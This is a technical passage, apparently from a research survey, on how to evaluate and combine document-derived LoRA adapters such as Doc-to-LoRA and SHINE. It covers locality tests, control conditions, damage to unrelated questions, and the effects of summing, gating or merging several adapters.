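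The adapters trained on 10 examples beat the hand-made edit near the emoticons but not on text in general. Those trained on 947 examples beat it on both. A penalty on a few passages had protected similar text but not the rest, so testing only near the emoticons would have ranked the 10-example adapters above the hand-made edit. The same could happen to any editor trained with a locality penalty, so its test text should come from a different source than its penalty text.

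Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a behaviour that only a few pieces of the model seemed to control. Their general measure can also miss side effects, because it leaves out every token where the edited piece matters. If that piece also responds to some colons outside emoticons, the measure doesn't count the damage there. Deciding which tokens are in scope without reference to the edit would be safer.

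A low average divergence can hide rare damage. If an edit shifts one token in a thousand by a divergence of 5 and leaves the others unchanged, the average is 0.005, the same as if every token had shifted by 0.005. The largest values are therefore worth checking as well as the mean. Divergence also doesn't distinguish improvement from harm. And because the models are predicting text they didn't write, this test, like teacher forcing, can't detect errors that accumulate when the edited model writes a long answer.

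### General benchmarks

Benchmarks in arithmetic, reading or general knowledge show whether an edit has broadly damaged the model's abilities. They come last because they are the least sensitive. An edit that corrupts the answers to every question about one car maker may not affect any benchmark item. The total score can also stay the same while 5% of the answers go from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, so it helps to count changed answers. Multiple-choice tests don't show whether the model still writes well or stops at the right point.

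Combining all the scores into one number loses most of this information. *KLOD* reports an unweighted mean of success, success on rewordings, locality and benchmark scores, but only as a summary, not to choose the method's settings. The mean would not change if an edit gained as much on success as it lost on locality.

### Scoring a revised passage

Zeng and colleagues score HyperEdit only on changed words, so damage to the rest of a passage affects its scores only indirectly. If the model makes five correct one-word changes and five unwanted ones, half of its changed words are wrong and the score falls. But a model that made no unwanted changes and got half of the required ones wrong could score about the same.

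The HyperEdit paper also leaves unclear exactly how the score treats unwanted changes. Its main text describes aligning the original passage with the correct revision, while its appendix aligns the correct revision with the model's output. As printed, the appendix's algorithm adds the same words to both sides of the comparison, which would give every output a perfect score. It therefore can't be the code that produced the published results.

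A direct measure would align the original passage with the model's output and count the changes to words that the correct revision keeps. Zhu, Lim and Kan's excess-patch measure is similar, but for code.

### Three controls

If accuracy on unrelated questions falls when a generated adapter is in place, the document's content may be responsible. The generator might also add a harmful update whatever text it receives, or the text might distract the model just as much if it were in the prompt. Three controls help separate these explanations.

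An empty request contains no edit, so any harm done by the adapter generated from it comes from having a generated adapter at all. The next section gives results for this control. An empty text is probably unlike anything in the generator's training data, so its adapter could be unusual. A bland text of ordinary length is therefore a useful second control.

An adapter generated from a different request can serve as a control, since it contains the same kind of content but from the wrong document. If it harms answers to unrelated questions as much as the original adapter does, the harm is not specific to one document. Any improvement it produces on questions about the original document does not depend on that document's content.

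Putting the same text in the frozen model's prompt shows what the text does without any change to the weights. This comparison matters most for generators trained by context distillation, because the teacher model had the text in its prompt.

Here is an example with invented numbers for accuracy on unrelated questions.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 70% |
| Adapter from an empty request | 66% |
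| Adapters from other documents, averaged | 62% |
| Adapter under test | 61% |
| Frozen model with the same document in its prompt | 64% |

The adapter lowers the score by nine points. Four of those points are lost even when the request is empty, and only one is specific to this document. Putting the document in the prompt instead would lower the score by six points, three fewer than the adapter. These subtractions are only a guide, because the effects may not be additive.

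The wrong adapter can also be used outside deliberate tests. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained one adapter for each of 15 recent research papers and chose among them by comparing the text of the question with the papers. This often activated an irrelevant adapter. Scores were well below those achieved when the right adapter was always used, and could fall below those of a single adapter trained on all the papers.

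### What another document's adapter can do

The best evidence for using the different-request control comes from *Mostly Reading* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026). The study used 150 English Wikipedia articles, 25 from each of six fields. Each article had its own rank-8 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained directly rather than generated by a hypernetwork. Another model wrote 12 questions with answers for each article, eight for training and four for testing. Each training example contained the article, a question and its answer.

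They tested each adapter in two ways. The open-book test put the article in the prompt and asked all four held-out questions. The fill-in-the-blank test left the article out and turned each of the three factual questions into a sentence with one gap, a form that no adapter had met in training. They then replaced the article's own adapter with a random one trained on another article, and computed

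share = (score with the other adapter − score with none) / (score with the own adapter − score with none).

The results below cover 26 collections of at least 16 articles each. The random adapters always came from outside the collection. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Open-book | Fill-in-the-blank, no article |
|---|---|---|
| Own adapter's advantage over no adapter | 0.330 | 0.105 |
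| Share recovered by a random adapter | 82% (77% to 87%) | 2% (−19% to 17%) |
| Share recovered by one adapter trained on the whole collection | 99% (93% to 106%) | 94% (70% to 139%) |

About four-fifths of the open-book improvement came from something every adapter had learned, which Pulici and colleagues describe as a habit of extracting answers from whatever text is in the prompt. Almost none of the improvement on the fill-in-the-blank test carried over. The last row shows that the fill-in-the-blank test can detect knowledge of the articles when an adapter contains it.

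Results from adapters trained on an article's questions without its text support the same conclusion. Their open-book score was 0.773, close to the full adapters' 0.822 and far above the base model's 0.504, but their recall on the fill-in-the-blank test was 0.132 lower than the base model's.

A test of stored knowledge needs to leave the article out of the prompt and also use a question format the adapter wasn't trained on. On ordinary closed-book questions, the base model scored 0.320 and the full adapters scored 0.399. Adapters trained on the right questions paired with the wrong article scored highest, at 0.456, because they had learned what an answer should look like. They recalled no more than the base model when the facts appeared as sentences with gaps to fill in.

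The adapters had largely the same effect on open-book answers even though their weight updates were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0066 between two adapters' updates. Comparing their weights would therefore not have revealed any of this.

One random adapter is too few for a control. Single draws scored from 0.57 to 1.19 times the score of the articles' own adapters, so Pulici and colleagues averaged five random adapters for each collection. Settings that look harmless can also change the result. In an early run, a default limit on the length of training examples cut off every answer for 44% of the articles, and adapters trained without the articles appeared to do better open-book than adapters trained with them. In another early run, the adapters were attached to a model with a different numerical precision from the one used in training, which inflated their fill-in-the-blank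 advantage by 0.045. The final advantage over all 150 articles was 0.094.

The exact shares may not carry over to other models or training methods. All the adapters were trained on the same prompt template and the base model was not, so some of the shared gain may come from learning the format. The base model's original training data also probably included these articles. Its fill-in-the-blank recall was already 81% of the own adapters' recall, which left little room for improvement and helps explain the wide intervals.

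The shared part could be even larger for generated adapters, because one network produces all of them. *Latent Merger* found a strong common direction in these adapters' weights, which suggests that it is, but measuring the effect on answers would require the same swap between documents.

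## What one generated adapter does to unrelated questions

Doc-to-LoRA's training never paired an adapter with a question unrelated to its source text, so Charakorn and colleagues tested what happens when a user asks one. They took questions from SQuAD, left out the passages that contain the answers, and generated the adapter from a different text. This was either a nearly empty request, the single line "You are a useful assistant.", or a book chapter of about 4,000 tokens from Project Gutenberg. Gemma-2-2B then had to answer the questions from what it already knew.

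For comparison, they put the same text in the frozen model's prompt and, separately, trained an adapter on it by ordinary context distillation, using ten generated questions. All scores are F1.

| | Assistant line | Book chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with the text in its prompt | 0.201 | 0.175 |
| Adapter generated by Doc-to-LoRA | 0.096 | 0.126 |
| Adapter trained by distillation | 0.211 | 0.203 |

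The generated adapter lowered the model's score by 52% with the assistant line and 28% with the chapter, while the distilled adapters did not lower it. It isn't clear whether these scores, like many in the paper, are fractions of the open-book score, but the percentages would be the same either way. Charakorn and colleagues used at most 500 questions per test. At that size the standard error of each difference is roughly 0.02, so the drop of 0.105 is far too large to be chance, and the drop of 0.049 is probably also real.

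The frozen model in the first row had an irrelevant text in its prompt, so its score isn't quite the right baseline. With no text and no adapter, the model's answers to SQuAD questions contained 18.5% of the correct words (recall), and 20.5% of the words it wrote were correct (precision). F1 can't exceed the average of the two, so the model alone would have scored at most 0.195. If the scales match, the assistant line in the prompt made almost no difference, the chapter lowered the score a little, and the distilled adapters barely changed it. Most of the loss therefore comes from the generated adapter, not the text.

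Low rank doesn't explain the harm either. The distilled adapters had the same rank as the generated ones and changed the same matrices. Pulici and colleagues also found little harm from adapters trained directly on the wrong document. For 30 Wikipedia articles, their model's recall on fill-in-the-blank questions was 0.422 with no adapter and 0.415 with randomly chosen adapters trained on other articles. Direct training did cause harm when they trained adapters on an article's questions without its text.

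The five-word line did more damage than the chapter. If the adapter did harm by overwriting old facts with new ones, a chapter full of names and events should have been worse. Perhaps most of the harm comes from having any generated adapter installed. The line is also unlike the web pages and reading passages in the training data, so it may have produced an unusually bad adapter. But the chapter was unusual too, since it was longer than any training text, the longest of which had 2,344 tokens.

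Alternatively, the adapter may have changed how the model writes more than what it knows. Adapters generated from questions instead of passages made the model so wordy that only 4% of the words it wrote were correct. The assistant line isn't a document either, so its adapter could have made the model similarly wordy, which would lower F1 without removing any facts. Separate figures for recall and precision would help distinguish wordiness from lost knowledge.

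Charakorn and colleagues suspect that Doc-to-LoRA learned from its training data to treat every question as being about the document. One could test this by training a second generator on the same data plus some unrelated questions, then repeating the experiment. If they are right, most of the loss should disappear. Reading the wrong answers would be an easier check, because a model that treats a SQuAD question as being about the book should give wrong answers full of the book's characters and places. The assistant line contains no characters or places, so this explanation fits the larger of the two losses less well.

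### Well-known facts mostly survive

Cheng, Shi and Li (2026), in *The Override Gap*, found much less damage with the same system. They generated adapters from documents that contradict something the model knows, such as one in which the UK's capital has moved from London to Birmingham, and then asked the model about other subjects. They also tested a strengthened adapter, meant to make the document's claim override what the model knows. When the frozen model answers a question confidently, this version doubles the A factor in the one-third of layers where the adapter is largest.

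| Unrelated test | No adapter | Generated adapter | Strengthened adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 multiple-choice questions on school subjects, Gemma | 88.5% | 90.8% | 88.5% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), Gemma | 10.0% | 13.5% | 13.8% |
| GSM8K, Mistral | 13.0% | 10.8% | 11.3% |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), Gemma | 31.5% | 28.0% | 20.2% |
| TruthfulQA, Mistral | 65.5% | 66.7% | 68.0% |

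Cheng and colleagues used 200 questions each from GSM8K and TruthfulQA and averaged the scores over three documents, so a change of three or four points could easily be chance. The ordinary generated adapter never changed a score by more than that, but the strengthened one lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by 11 points.

In two small tests, the model wrote its own answers. The first had 15 general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest. The model got 14 right without an adapter and an average of 13.7 with strengthened adapters from 15 documents. In the second, the adapters came from texts on subjects such as bonsai and sourdough bread, and the questions covered 30 well-known facts. The model got 24 right without an adapter and 21 with one.

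An adapter halves the score on SQuAD but barely affects these tests, perhaps partly because a multiple-choice test can't detect wordiness or a wrong name. Cheng and colleagues' account of why corrections fail suggests another reason. The model gives every possible answer a score. When a document contradicts a known fact, the old answer starts with a higher score than the document's answer, and the adapter has to raise the document's answer by more than the difference. They sorted 194 contradicted facts by the probability the frozen Gemma model gave the true answer. The adapter made the model give the document's answer 68% of the time in the quarter with the lowest probabilities, but only 16% of the time in the quarter with the highest.

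The same arithmetic should apply to accidental changes. Suppose the model's score for the right answer is 0.5 above the runner-up for an obscure date and 6 above it for the capital of France. An adapter generated for an unrelated document that raises the runner-up by 1 will change the date but not the capital. SQuAD questions mostly ask for details that Gemma barely knows, since it scores about 0.2 on them without the passage, and TruthfulQA pairs each truth with a tempting falsehood, so the right answer's lead is probably small on both tests. This would explain why they showed the largest losses, but it is an inference, because Cheng and colleagues sorted only the facts they were trying to change, and nobody has yet sorted unrelated questions in the same way.

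Some of their evidence for the account is weaker than it looks. They measured the lead and the push separately for each of the 194 facts and found that comparing the two predicted the outcome every time. But they defined the push as the change in scores between the frozen model and the adapted one, so by definition

push − lead = final score of the document's answer − final score of the old answer.

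The left side is positive exactly when the document's answer ends up ahead, so the prediction could have failed only if a third answer had beaten both. The push also varied widely between documents, with a standard deviation 1.61 times its mean, which contradicts the paper's initial claim that it is about the same for every document. The relation between prior knowledge and success doesn't depend on either point. It also appeared on Mistral-7B, where the success rate was 55% to 59% for most facts and 19% for the 16 that the model knew best.

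### Mixed-up answers about the right document

An adapter can also make the model answer one question with the answer to another question about the same document. Derehag (2026) examined this in *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* while considering Doc-to-LoRA for storing user memories. The test used 400 questions on 57 SQuAD passages, with one adapter per passage. Gemma's F1 was 0.755 with the adapter and 0.882 with the passage in its prompt.

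He then took the questions that the model could answer with the passage in its prompt and looked at the wrong answers it gave without the passage.

| | Wrong answers | Matched another question's answer | Matched some phrase in the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the adapter | 65 | 46% | 57% |
| Frozen model, no passage | 291 | 10% | 11% |

Nearly half of the adapted model's errors were correct answers to a different question about the same passage. As Derehag points out, the gap between 46% and 10% doesn't measure how often the adapter mixes up facts. The frozen model never had the passage, so it was unlikely to produce phrases from it. A model that had absorbed the passage and then guessed would often give the answer to another question by chance, especially since each passage has about seven questions. A fairer baseline would be a name or date, whichever the question calls for, picked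 at random from the passage.

Derehag tested whether wrong answers occurred because the right answer was missing from the adapter or because the model failed to use it. He trained a simple probe to read the generator's internal vectors, just before the generator turns them into A and B, and detect which words were in the passage. The probe ranked the words of the correct answer at about the 88th percentile when the model went on to answer correctly, and at the 85th when it didn't. The generator had therefore encoded the answer almost as well in both cases. Some of that information could still have been lost in the final conversion to weights, which the probe doesn't cover.

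More training on the same passage improved some answers and worsened others. Derehag used generated practice questions to fit adapters to each of 160 passages, then tested them on 864 SQuAD questions. For the 466 whose answers had come up in practice, F1 rose from Doc-to-LoRA's 0.846 to between 0.882 and 0.903, depending on the rank. For the other 398, it fell from 0.626 to about 0.59. The overall score hardly changed, and raising the rank from 8 to 64 didn't help. As when MEND attributed the Volkswagen Golf to Opel, learning one answer disturbed the answers to similar questions, although here every question was within the scope of the edit.

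Derehag tested a possible remedy, giving the generator the question as well as the passage. The three versions, each trained differently, all scored slightly lower than the original generator (0.727 to 0.742, compared with 0.755).

Some of the problem arises while the model is writing its answer. In a separate set of 402 questions, Derehag limited when the model had access to a passage in its prompt. The model scored 0.688 with unrestricted access, 0.444 with access only while processing the question, and 0.427 with access only while writing the answer. A model given the passage in its prompt therefore depends on continued access to it while writing. The adapter alone scored 0.633 on these questions. Giving the adapted model access to the passage while writing raised this to 0.658, closing a little under half of the gap to the score with unrestricted access.

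### What generated adapters have in common

If installing a generated adapter does harm whichever document it was made from, the adapters for different documents should have something in common. *Latent Merger* measured how similar they are. The study generated an adapter for each of 500 SQuAD passages and trained others on the same passages, using either the text itself or questions and answers. It then put all the numbers in each adapter's update BA into one vector. The norm of this vector is its length, and the cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

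| Adapters | Model | Average norm | Mean cosine between documents | Share of squared norm along the main direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by SHINE | Qwen3-8B | 209.4 | 0.888 | 88.8% |
| Trained on the text | Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Trained on questions and answers | Qwen3-8B | 6.1 | 0.025 | 2.6% |
| Generated by Doc-to-LoRA | Gemma-2-2B | 30.2 | 0.144 | 15.5% |
| Trained on the text | Gemma-2-2B | 5.6 | 0.005 | 0.6% |
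| Trained on questions and answers | Gemma-2-2B | 3.5 | 0.014 | 1.5% |

A mean cosine can be turned into the size of the common part. Suppose there are n adapters, all with norm R, and the mean cosine between different adapters is c. Write each update as the average m of all the updates plus a remainder that is specific to its document. The squared norm of m is the average of all n² dot products between updates. In n of these, an update is multiplied by itself, which gives R². The other n(n − 1) average cR². Therefore

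|m|² = R²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)c] ≈ cR² when n is large.

The remainders sum to zero, so their average squared norm is the rest of R², about (1 − c)R². A mean cosine of c therefore means that a fraction of about c of the squared norm comes from a part that is the same for every document.

For SHINE this gives

- common part: 209.4 × √0.888 ≈ 197
- specific part: 209.4 × √0.112 ≈ 70.

The two parts combine like the short sides of a right triangle, so 197² + 70² ≈ 209². For Doc-to-LoRA, the common part is about 11.5 and the specific part about 27.9. The derivation assumes that the adapters' norms are all equal, which they aren't, but the last column of the table can be used to check the formula. With 500 adapters, the formula predicts shares of 88.8% and 14.6%, and the study found 88.8% and 15.5%.

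Almost nine-tenths of a SHINE adapter's squared norm is therefore the same for every document. For Doc-to-LoRA, the shared fraction is about a seventh. Even without the shared part, generated adapters have much larger norms than trained ones. The document-specific part of a SHINE adapter has a norm of 70, over eight times that of a whole adapter trained on the same model. For Doc-to-LoRA, the ratio is at least five.

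The norms of the two generators are harder to compare because the generators work on different models, and SHINE changes 252 matrices while Doc-to-LoRA changes 26. If each total norm were spread evenly across the matrices, SHINE's would be about 13 per matrix and Doc-to-LoRA's about 6, a much smaller gap than between the totals of 209 and 30.

Some of the overlap between Doc-to-LoRA's updates may be by design. According to Derehag, the released system adds the same fixed rank-8 adapter for every document, alongside the generated one. If the measured updates include this fixed adapter, it accounts for some of the overlap.

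Trained adapters with near-zero cosines can still have similar effects, as the swaps between Wikipedia articles showed. Different random starts alone can make two updates almost orthogonal. Pulici and colleagues calculated that two of their rank-8 adapters would have a cosine of about 0.0018 even if they received identical gradients from different starts. Cosines between weights therefore exaggerate the difference between trained and generated adapters, because a generator uses the same network to make every adapter, without a separate random start for each.

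The common part may cause the losses on unrelated questions, but this is an inference. It is present whatever the request, which would explain how a five-word line could do so much damage. However, *Latent Merger* measured weights and answers about the documents, not answers to unrelated questions. Charakorn and colleagues' test covered only Doc-to-LoRA, whose specific part is more than twice as large as its common part and could do the damage by itself. The common part might even be useful, for example by teaching the model to give short answers.

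Two experiments could test whether the part that generated adapters have in common causes the loss. The first would install only the average of many adapters and ask the model unrelated questions. If the score fell as far as it does with an ordinary generated adapter, the common part would be enough to explain the loss. The second would subtract the average from each adapter and check whether the loss disappears while the model can still answer questions about the document. For Doc-to-LoRA, an even simpler test is to run the model with only the fixed adapter.

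### Combining the adapter with other knowledge

There is some evidence from SHINE that adapters for different documents push the model's internal state in a common direction, and that this push affects its answers. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning*, started with 3,268 facts that Qwen3-8B knew. For each fact, they wrote two different false statements, put one in the prompt and generated an adapter from the other. The model then had three conflicting answers to choose from.

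The model gave the prompt's answer 57.1% of the time, the adapter's 27.2% and its own original answer 8.75%. The remaining 6.95% matched none of them. The model kept its original answer mainly where the frozen model had assigned that answer a high probability. The answer's first token had an average probability of 0.962 in those cases, compared with 0.842 where the model gave the prompt's answer and 0.885 where it gave the adapter's. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding on Doc-to-LoRA.

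Zheng and colleagues then swapped the two false statements between the prompt and the adapter and asked again. Where the model had followed the prompt, it did so again in 71% of cases. Where it had followed the adapter, it did so again in 46% of cases, and in 40% it chose the same statement as before, which was now in the prompt. So the model's choice depended more on where a statement was than on its content, though the content clearly mattered too.

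To see what the adapters did inside the model, the researchers recorded how each one shifted the model's internal vector just before it began to answer. They averaged the shifts over 1,000 examples, keeping only the component at right angles to the original vector, and added the result to the model's vector in 100 new three-way conflicts. The more they added, the more probability moved to the adapter's answer. Averaging over so many different facts should cancel most of what is specific to any one of them, so the averaged shift seems to be a general push towards answering from the adapter.

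If the same push occurs when the question is unrelated to the document, it would produce the behavior that Charakorn and colleagues suspect in Doc-to-LoRA. But the adapter contained an answer to the question in each of these 100 examples, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the adapter doesn't contain one.

Many questions within the scope of an edit require combining a fact from the document with one from elsewhere. Suppose an adapter contains the invented fact that Velmor Tash lives in Kenya. To name the capital of the country where Tash lives, the model has to get Kenya from the adapter and Nairobi from its own knowledge. Zheng and colleagues built 2,400 two-step questions of this kind from real facts and facts with made-up names.

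A model could get such a question right without linking the two facts, by giving the only capital it has been told about. The experiment therefore included a second chain with the same relations but different names, and each question was about only one chain. The last two columns show the model's answers to questions about chain A when both chains were present.

| First fact from | Second fact from | Correct, one chain | Answer to A | Answer to B |
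|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompt | 80.1% | 82.1% | 4.6% |
| Prompt | Model | 83.0% | 62.9% | 0.3% |
| Model | Adapter | 3.1% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Adapter | Model | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Prompt | Adapter | 55.3% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| Adapter | Prompt | 96.4% | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The model combined its own knowledge with the prompt quite well. It almost never combined its own knowledge with the adapter, and usually stopped after the first step, which in the example would mean answering "Kenya". The score in the last row is 96.4% with one chain but falls to 1.5% when a second is added, and 88% of the answers then match nothing in either chain. Results were similar for three-step questions. With one chain, between 22% and 68% of the answers were correct, depending on which source held which fact, but with two, the model chose the two chains' endpoints about equally often.

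When the adapter held the first fact and the model the second, the model often confused one person with another. Suppose the adapter also contains the fact that Orlin Besk lives in Peru. For questions like the one about Tash, the model gave the equivalent of "Kenya" 47.6% of the time and the equivalent of "Peru" 46.1%. It identified that the question was about where someone lives, but picked the right person barely more often than the wrong one. Derehag's mixed-up answers suggest a similar weakness in Doc-to-LoRA, where the passage's answers are available to the model but only loosely tied to their questions.

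Cheng and colleagues got a very different result on two-step questions. For example, one of their documents places an invented company in Portland, Oregon, and the question requires the model to know the capital of Oregon. With Doc-to-LoRA adapters, Gemma answered 68% of 50 such questions correctly and Mistral answered 78%, compared with 74% for Gemma with the document in its prompt. Cheng and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in up to 64 tokens, so the model had room to write down the intermediate step, whereas Zheng and colleagues told the model to give only the final name. The two studies also used different generators and base models, and made-up names may be harder for an adapter to keep apart than real ones. It is too early to conclude that generated adapters can't be combined with what a model already knows.

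All of these two-step questions concern people and things that the documents mention or that a chain leads to. Locality is a bigger worry for people the document never mentions. If an adapter responds to "where does this person live?" almost regardless of the person, the model could start answering "Kenya" for people whose homes it knew before the edit. A SQuAD question paired with a book chapter would not reveal this, nor would a question about the largest planet. The test would need questions that ask about a relation from the document but name a different subject, as CounterFact's neighbouring-subject questions do for single-fact edits.

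## What happens when several edits are active

Most uses of editing need more than one edit at a time, and an operator can combine edits in three ways. The operator can keep a separate adapter for each request and have the model add their effects as it runs. The operator can also merge several adapters into one of the original size, or write each edit permanently into the weights and compute the next edit from the changed model. Individual adapters are easier to remove when they are summed than when they are merged. Removing an early permanent edit would disturb the later ones, because the editor computed them with the early edit in place.

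### How fast a sum grows

A sum of K adapters of rank r has rank up to Kr, so eight Doc-to-LoRA adapters can move a layer's output in up to 64 directions instead of eight. The size of the update grows too. The sum is K times the average update, so with R and c again standing for the updates' norm and mean cosine, the previous section's formula gives its squared norm:

|ΔW₁ + … + ΔW_K|² = R²[K + K(K − 1)c].

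Updates at right angles (c = 0) have a sum whose norm grows with √K, while the sum of identical updates (c = 1) grows with K. The norms and cosines that *Latent Merger* measured give these estimates for eight documents:

| Adapters | Norm of one | Mean cosine | Norm of eight summed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the text, Gemma-2-2B | 5.6 | 0.005 | 16 | 2.9 times |
| Generated by Doc-to-LoRA | 30.2 | 0.144 | 121 | 4.0 times |
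| Generated by SHINE | 209.4 | 0.888 | about 1,590 | 7.6 times |

The part that all generated adapters share grows in proportion to K, while the document-specific parts partly cancel, so their sum grows with √K. For Doc-to-LoRA, going from K = 1 to K = 8 raises the shared part from 11.5 to about 92 and the sum of the specific parts from 27.9 to 79. The relevant document's specific part stays at 27.9, less than a quarter of the total. These figures are too high if the measured updates include the system's fixed adapter, which the model adds only once.

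### One relevant document among eight

Derehag tested how well Gemma-2-2B answers when several Doc-to-LoRA adapters are active and only one of them is relevant. He used 1,260 questions on 180 SQuAD passages. For each question, one adapter came from the passage with the answer, and the others came from unrelated passages, which he calls distractors. With eight documents, the F1 scores were:

| Condition | F1 |
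|---|---|
| All eight passages in the prompt | 0.870 |
| Only the relevant adapter | 0.740 |
| All eight adapters, each scaled by 1/√8 | 0.301 |
| All eight adapters, summed | 0.198 |

When several adapters are added together, every adapter acts on every question, because no step selects the relevant one. A model that has the passages in its prompt can concentrate on the relevant passage.

A second test, with 1,127 other questions, shows how the score falls as documents are added. The last column shows the results with gates, described below, that Derehag trained to suppress the distractors.

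| Documents | In the prompt | Summed | Scaled by 1/√K | Trained gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.873 | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.863 | 0.618 | 0.604 | 0.605 |
| 4 | 0.858 | 0.445 | 0.421 | 0.418 |
| 8 | 0.849 | 0.200 | 0.283 | 0.289 |
| 16 | 0.825 | 0.026 | 0.229 | 0.184 |

With 16 summed adapters, the model scores below the 0.106 that *Latent Merger* reports for it on SQuAD without a passage or adapter. Qwen3-4B deteriorated in the same way. The share of its answers that contained the right phrase fell from 68% with one document to 7% with eight and zero with 16.

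These results contrast with Charakorn and colleagues' hidden-number experiment, where Doc-to-LoRA summed the adapters of 40 chunks and still found the number almost every time. Those chunks came from one text, and the filler contained no other numbers to confuse with the right one. SQuAD passages are full of names and dates that could answer a question about a different passage. This difference probably explains much of the gap, though nobody has tested it directly.

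Scaling multiplies each A by 1/√K, which offsets the growth of a sum of unrelated updates. But it also shrinks the relevant adapter, to 35% of its normal strength when K is eight. That would explain why scaling slightly lowers the score with two or four documents and helps only when the sum is large enough to do serious damage.

### Why removing the distractors late does not help

To find where in the model the damage occurs, Derehag let all the adapters act in the early layers and kept only the relevant one from a chosen layer onwards. For comparison, he removed every document's adapter, including the relevant one, from the early layers. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, numbered from 0.

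| Only the relevant adapter from layer | Eight adapters before it | Sixteen adapters before it | None before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.740 | 0.742 | 0.740 |
| 4 | 0.708 | 0.591 | 0.724 |
| 8 | 0.611 | 0.111 | 0.633 |
| 13 | 0.466 | 0.035 | 0.480 |
| 18 | 0.388 | 0.024 | not reported |
| 22 | 0.234 | 0.015 | not reported |

With eight documents, the damage builds up gradually through the model's layers. Using all eight adapters in the early layers works about as well as using none there, so the distractors roughly cancel the relevant adapter's early contribution. With 16 documents, using all the adapters in the early layers is far worse than using none. Doing so in just the first eight layers lowers the score to 0.111, and selecting only the relevant adapter in the later layers can't repair the damage.

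Derehag decided in advance to call the damage concentrated in the early layers only if the loss a third of the way through the model was at least half the loss at two-thirds. With eight documents, it was only 36% to 37% of the loss at two-thirds, on Gemma with two sets of questions and on Qwen3-4B.

It also matters when the distractors are switched off within a request. As the model processes a question, it stores vectors for each token and uses them to write the answer. Distractors active during processing alter these vectors, which aren't recomputed when the distractors are switched off. When Derehag removed the distractors just as the model began to write, the score was only 0.313. Removing them one token earlier, at the end of the prompt, raised it to 0.430, still far below 0.740.

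The relevant adapter also has to be active while the model processes the question. When no document's adapter acted on the question and the relevant one started at the last token of the prompt, the score was 0.437. An approximate correction of the stored vectors raised it to 0.569. A system that chooses an adapter only when the answer begins will therefore lose much of the benefit, even if it always chooses correctly.

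### Why the trained gates failed

To select the right adapter from the start, Derehag trained a small network that uses the model's internal state to identify which one is relevant. For each document, the network outputs eight multipliers, one for each rank-one part of that document's adapter. A multiplier of 1 leaves the part essentially unchanged, and 0 removes it. The training data mixed different numbers of documents, and the loss rewarded both correct answers and telling the relevant document from the distractors.

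The gates did no better than simple scaling with eight documents and worse with 16. One reason is that the early layers don't clearly distinguish the relevant document from the distractors. Derehag trained a separate probe to identify the relevant document from a single layer's state. With eight documents, the probe ranked the relevant one above a given distractor 85% of the time at layer 8, but only 55% to 71% of the time in layers 0 to 5. By the time the distinction is clear, the distractors have already affected several layers.

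Even at 85%, one of the seven distractors ranks above the relevant document on average. With 16 documents, the best layer reached 74%, so on average about four of the 15 distractors ranked above the relevant one.

Timing can't be the whole explanation, however. Perfect selection from layer 8 onwards would have scored 0.611, more than twice the gates' 0.289, although the two scores are for different sets of questions. Derehag did not identify the other causes, and a different design or training method might do better. Another trained network, which corrected the layer's output instead of gating the adapters, scored 0.348 with eight documents and 0.251 with 16.

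### A test with user memories

Derehag's company, MidBrain, makes a memory system that stores past conversations with each user and condenses them into lasting facts and preferences. The condensed memory goes into most prompts, so storing it in an adapter could avoid reprocessing it each time.

The test used Qwen3-4B and 4,878 multiple-choice questions about 195 user profiles. Every prompt in the table also contained relevant excerpts from past conversations as text.

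| How the model received the condensed memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.376 |
| As text | 0.390 |
| One adapter generated from all of it together | 0.391 |
| Separate adapters for each entry, summed | 0.274 |
| Separate adapters, summed and scaled | 0.387 |

A single adapter generated from all the entries matched the accuracy of giving the model the condensed memory as text. This is weak evidence for the adapter, because the text raises accuracy by only about 0.013 and an adapter that did nothing would have come close. The harm from summing adapters is clear, since it reduced accuracy to about 0.10 below what the model achieved without the condensed memory.

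Scaling removed nearly all of this harm but helped much less with the SQuAD questions. This is probably because the adapters were the only source of the answer on SQuAD, while in the other case the prompt already contained useful excerpts and the adapters only had to avoid interfering.

The savings were modest too. Moving the condensed memory into an adapter shortened the memory text in the prompt from 10,159 tokens to 8,736. In a separate speed test with four documents per user, Gemma with adapters ran at 0.83 times its speed with text when it served one user at a time, and 1.09 times when it served 16. Qwen gained more, reaching 1.66 times with 16 users. Derehag concluded that there was little evidence for replacing text memory with Doc-to-LoRA.

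### Merging several adapters into one

Merging keeps the adapter at its original size however many documents go into it. One way is to average the updates and keep only the r strongest directions of the result. This cuts each document's contribution to 1/K of its strength before anything else is lost. Another way is to average the A factors and the B factors separately, which for two documents gives

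½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

The last two terms belong to neither adapter, because each combines one document's output directions with the other document's input directions. The factor of ¼ also makes each original update half as strong as in an ordinary average. Pulici and colleagues made this scaling error in their early runs. Open-book scores, relative to those of each article's own adapter, fell from 0.82 with four articles to 0.62 with 32, and the researchers at first attributed the drop to merging itself. With the scale corrected, the relative scores stayed between 0.95 and 1.01.

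*Latent Merger* combines documents earlier, before the generator produces an adapter. Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE both turn a document into internal vectors, called latents, and then turn the latents into A and B. Latent Merger averages the latents of all the documents, and a small three-layer transformer compares them and adds a learned correction to the average. The generator's frozen final stage then decodes the result into a single rank-8 adapter. The correction starts at zero, so before training the method only averages the latents.

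Each training example has two to five SQuAD passages and one question about each. The model answers all the questions with the same merged adapter, and the loss measures how far its predictions are from those it makes with each passage's own adapter. This is context distillation with an adapter in place of the document. Training changes only the small transformer's weights and the strength of its correction.

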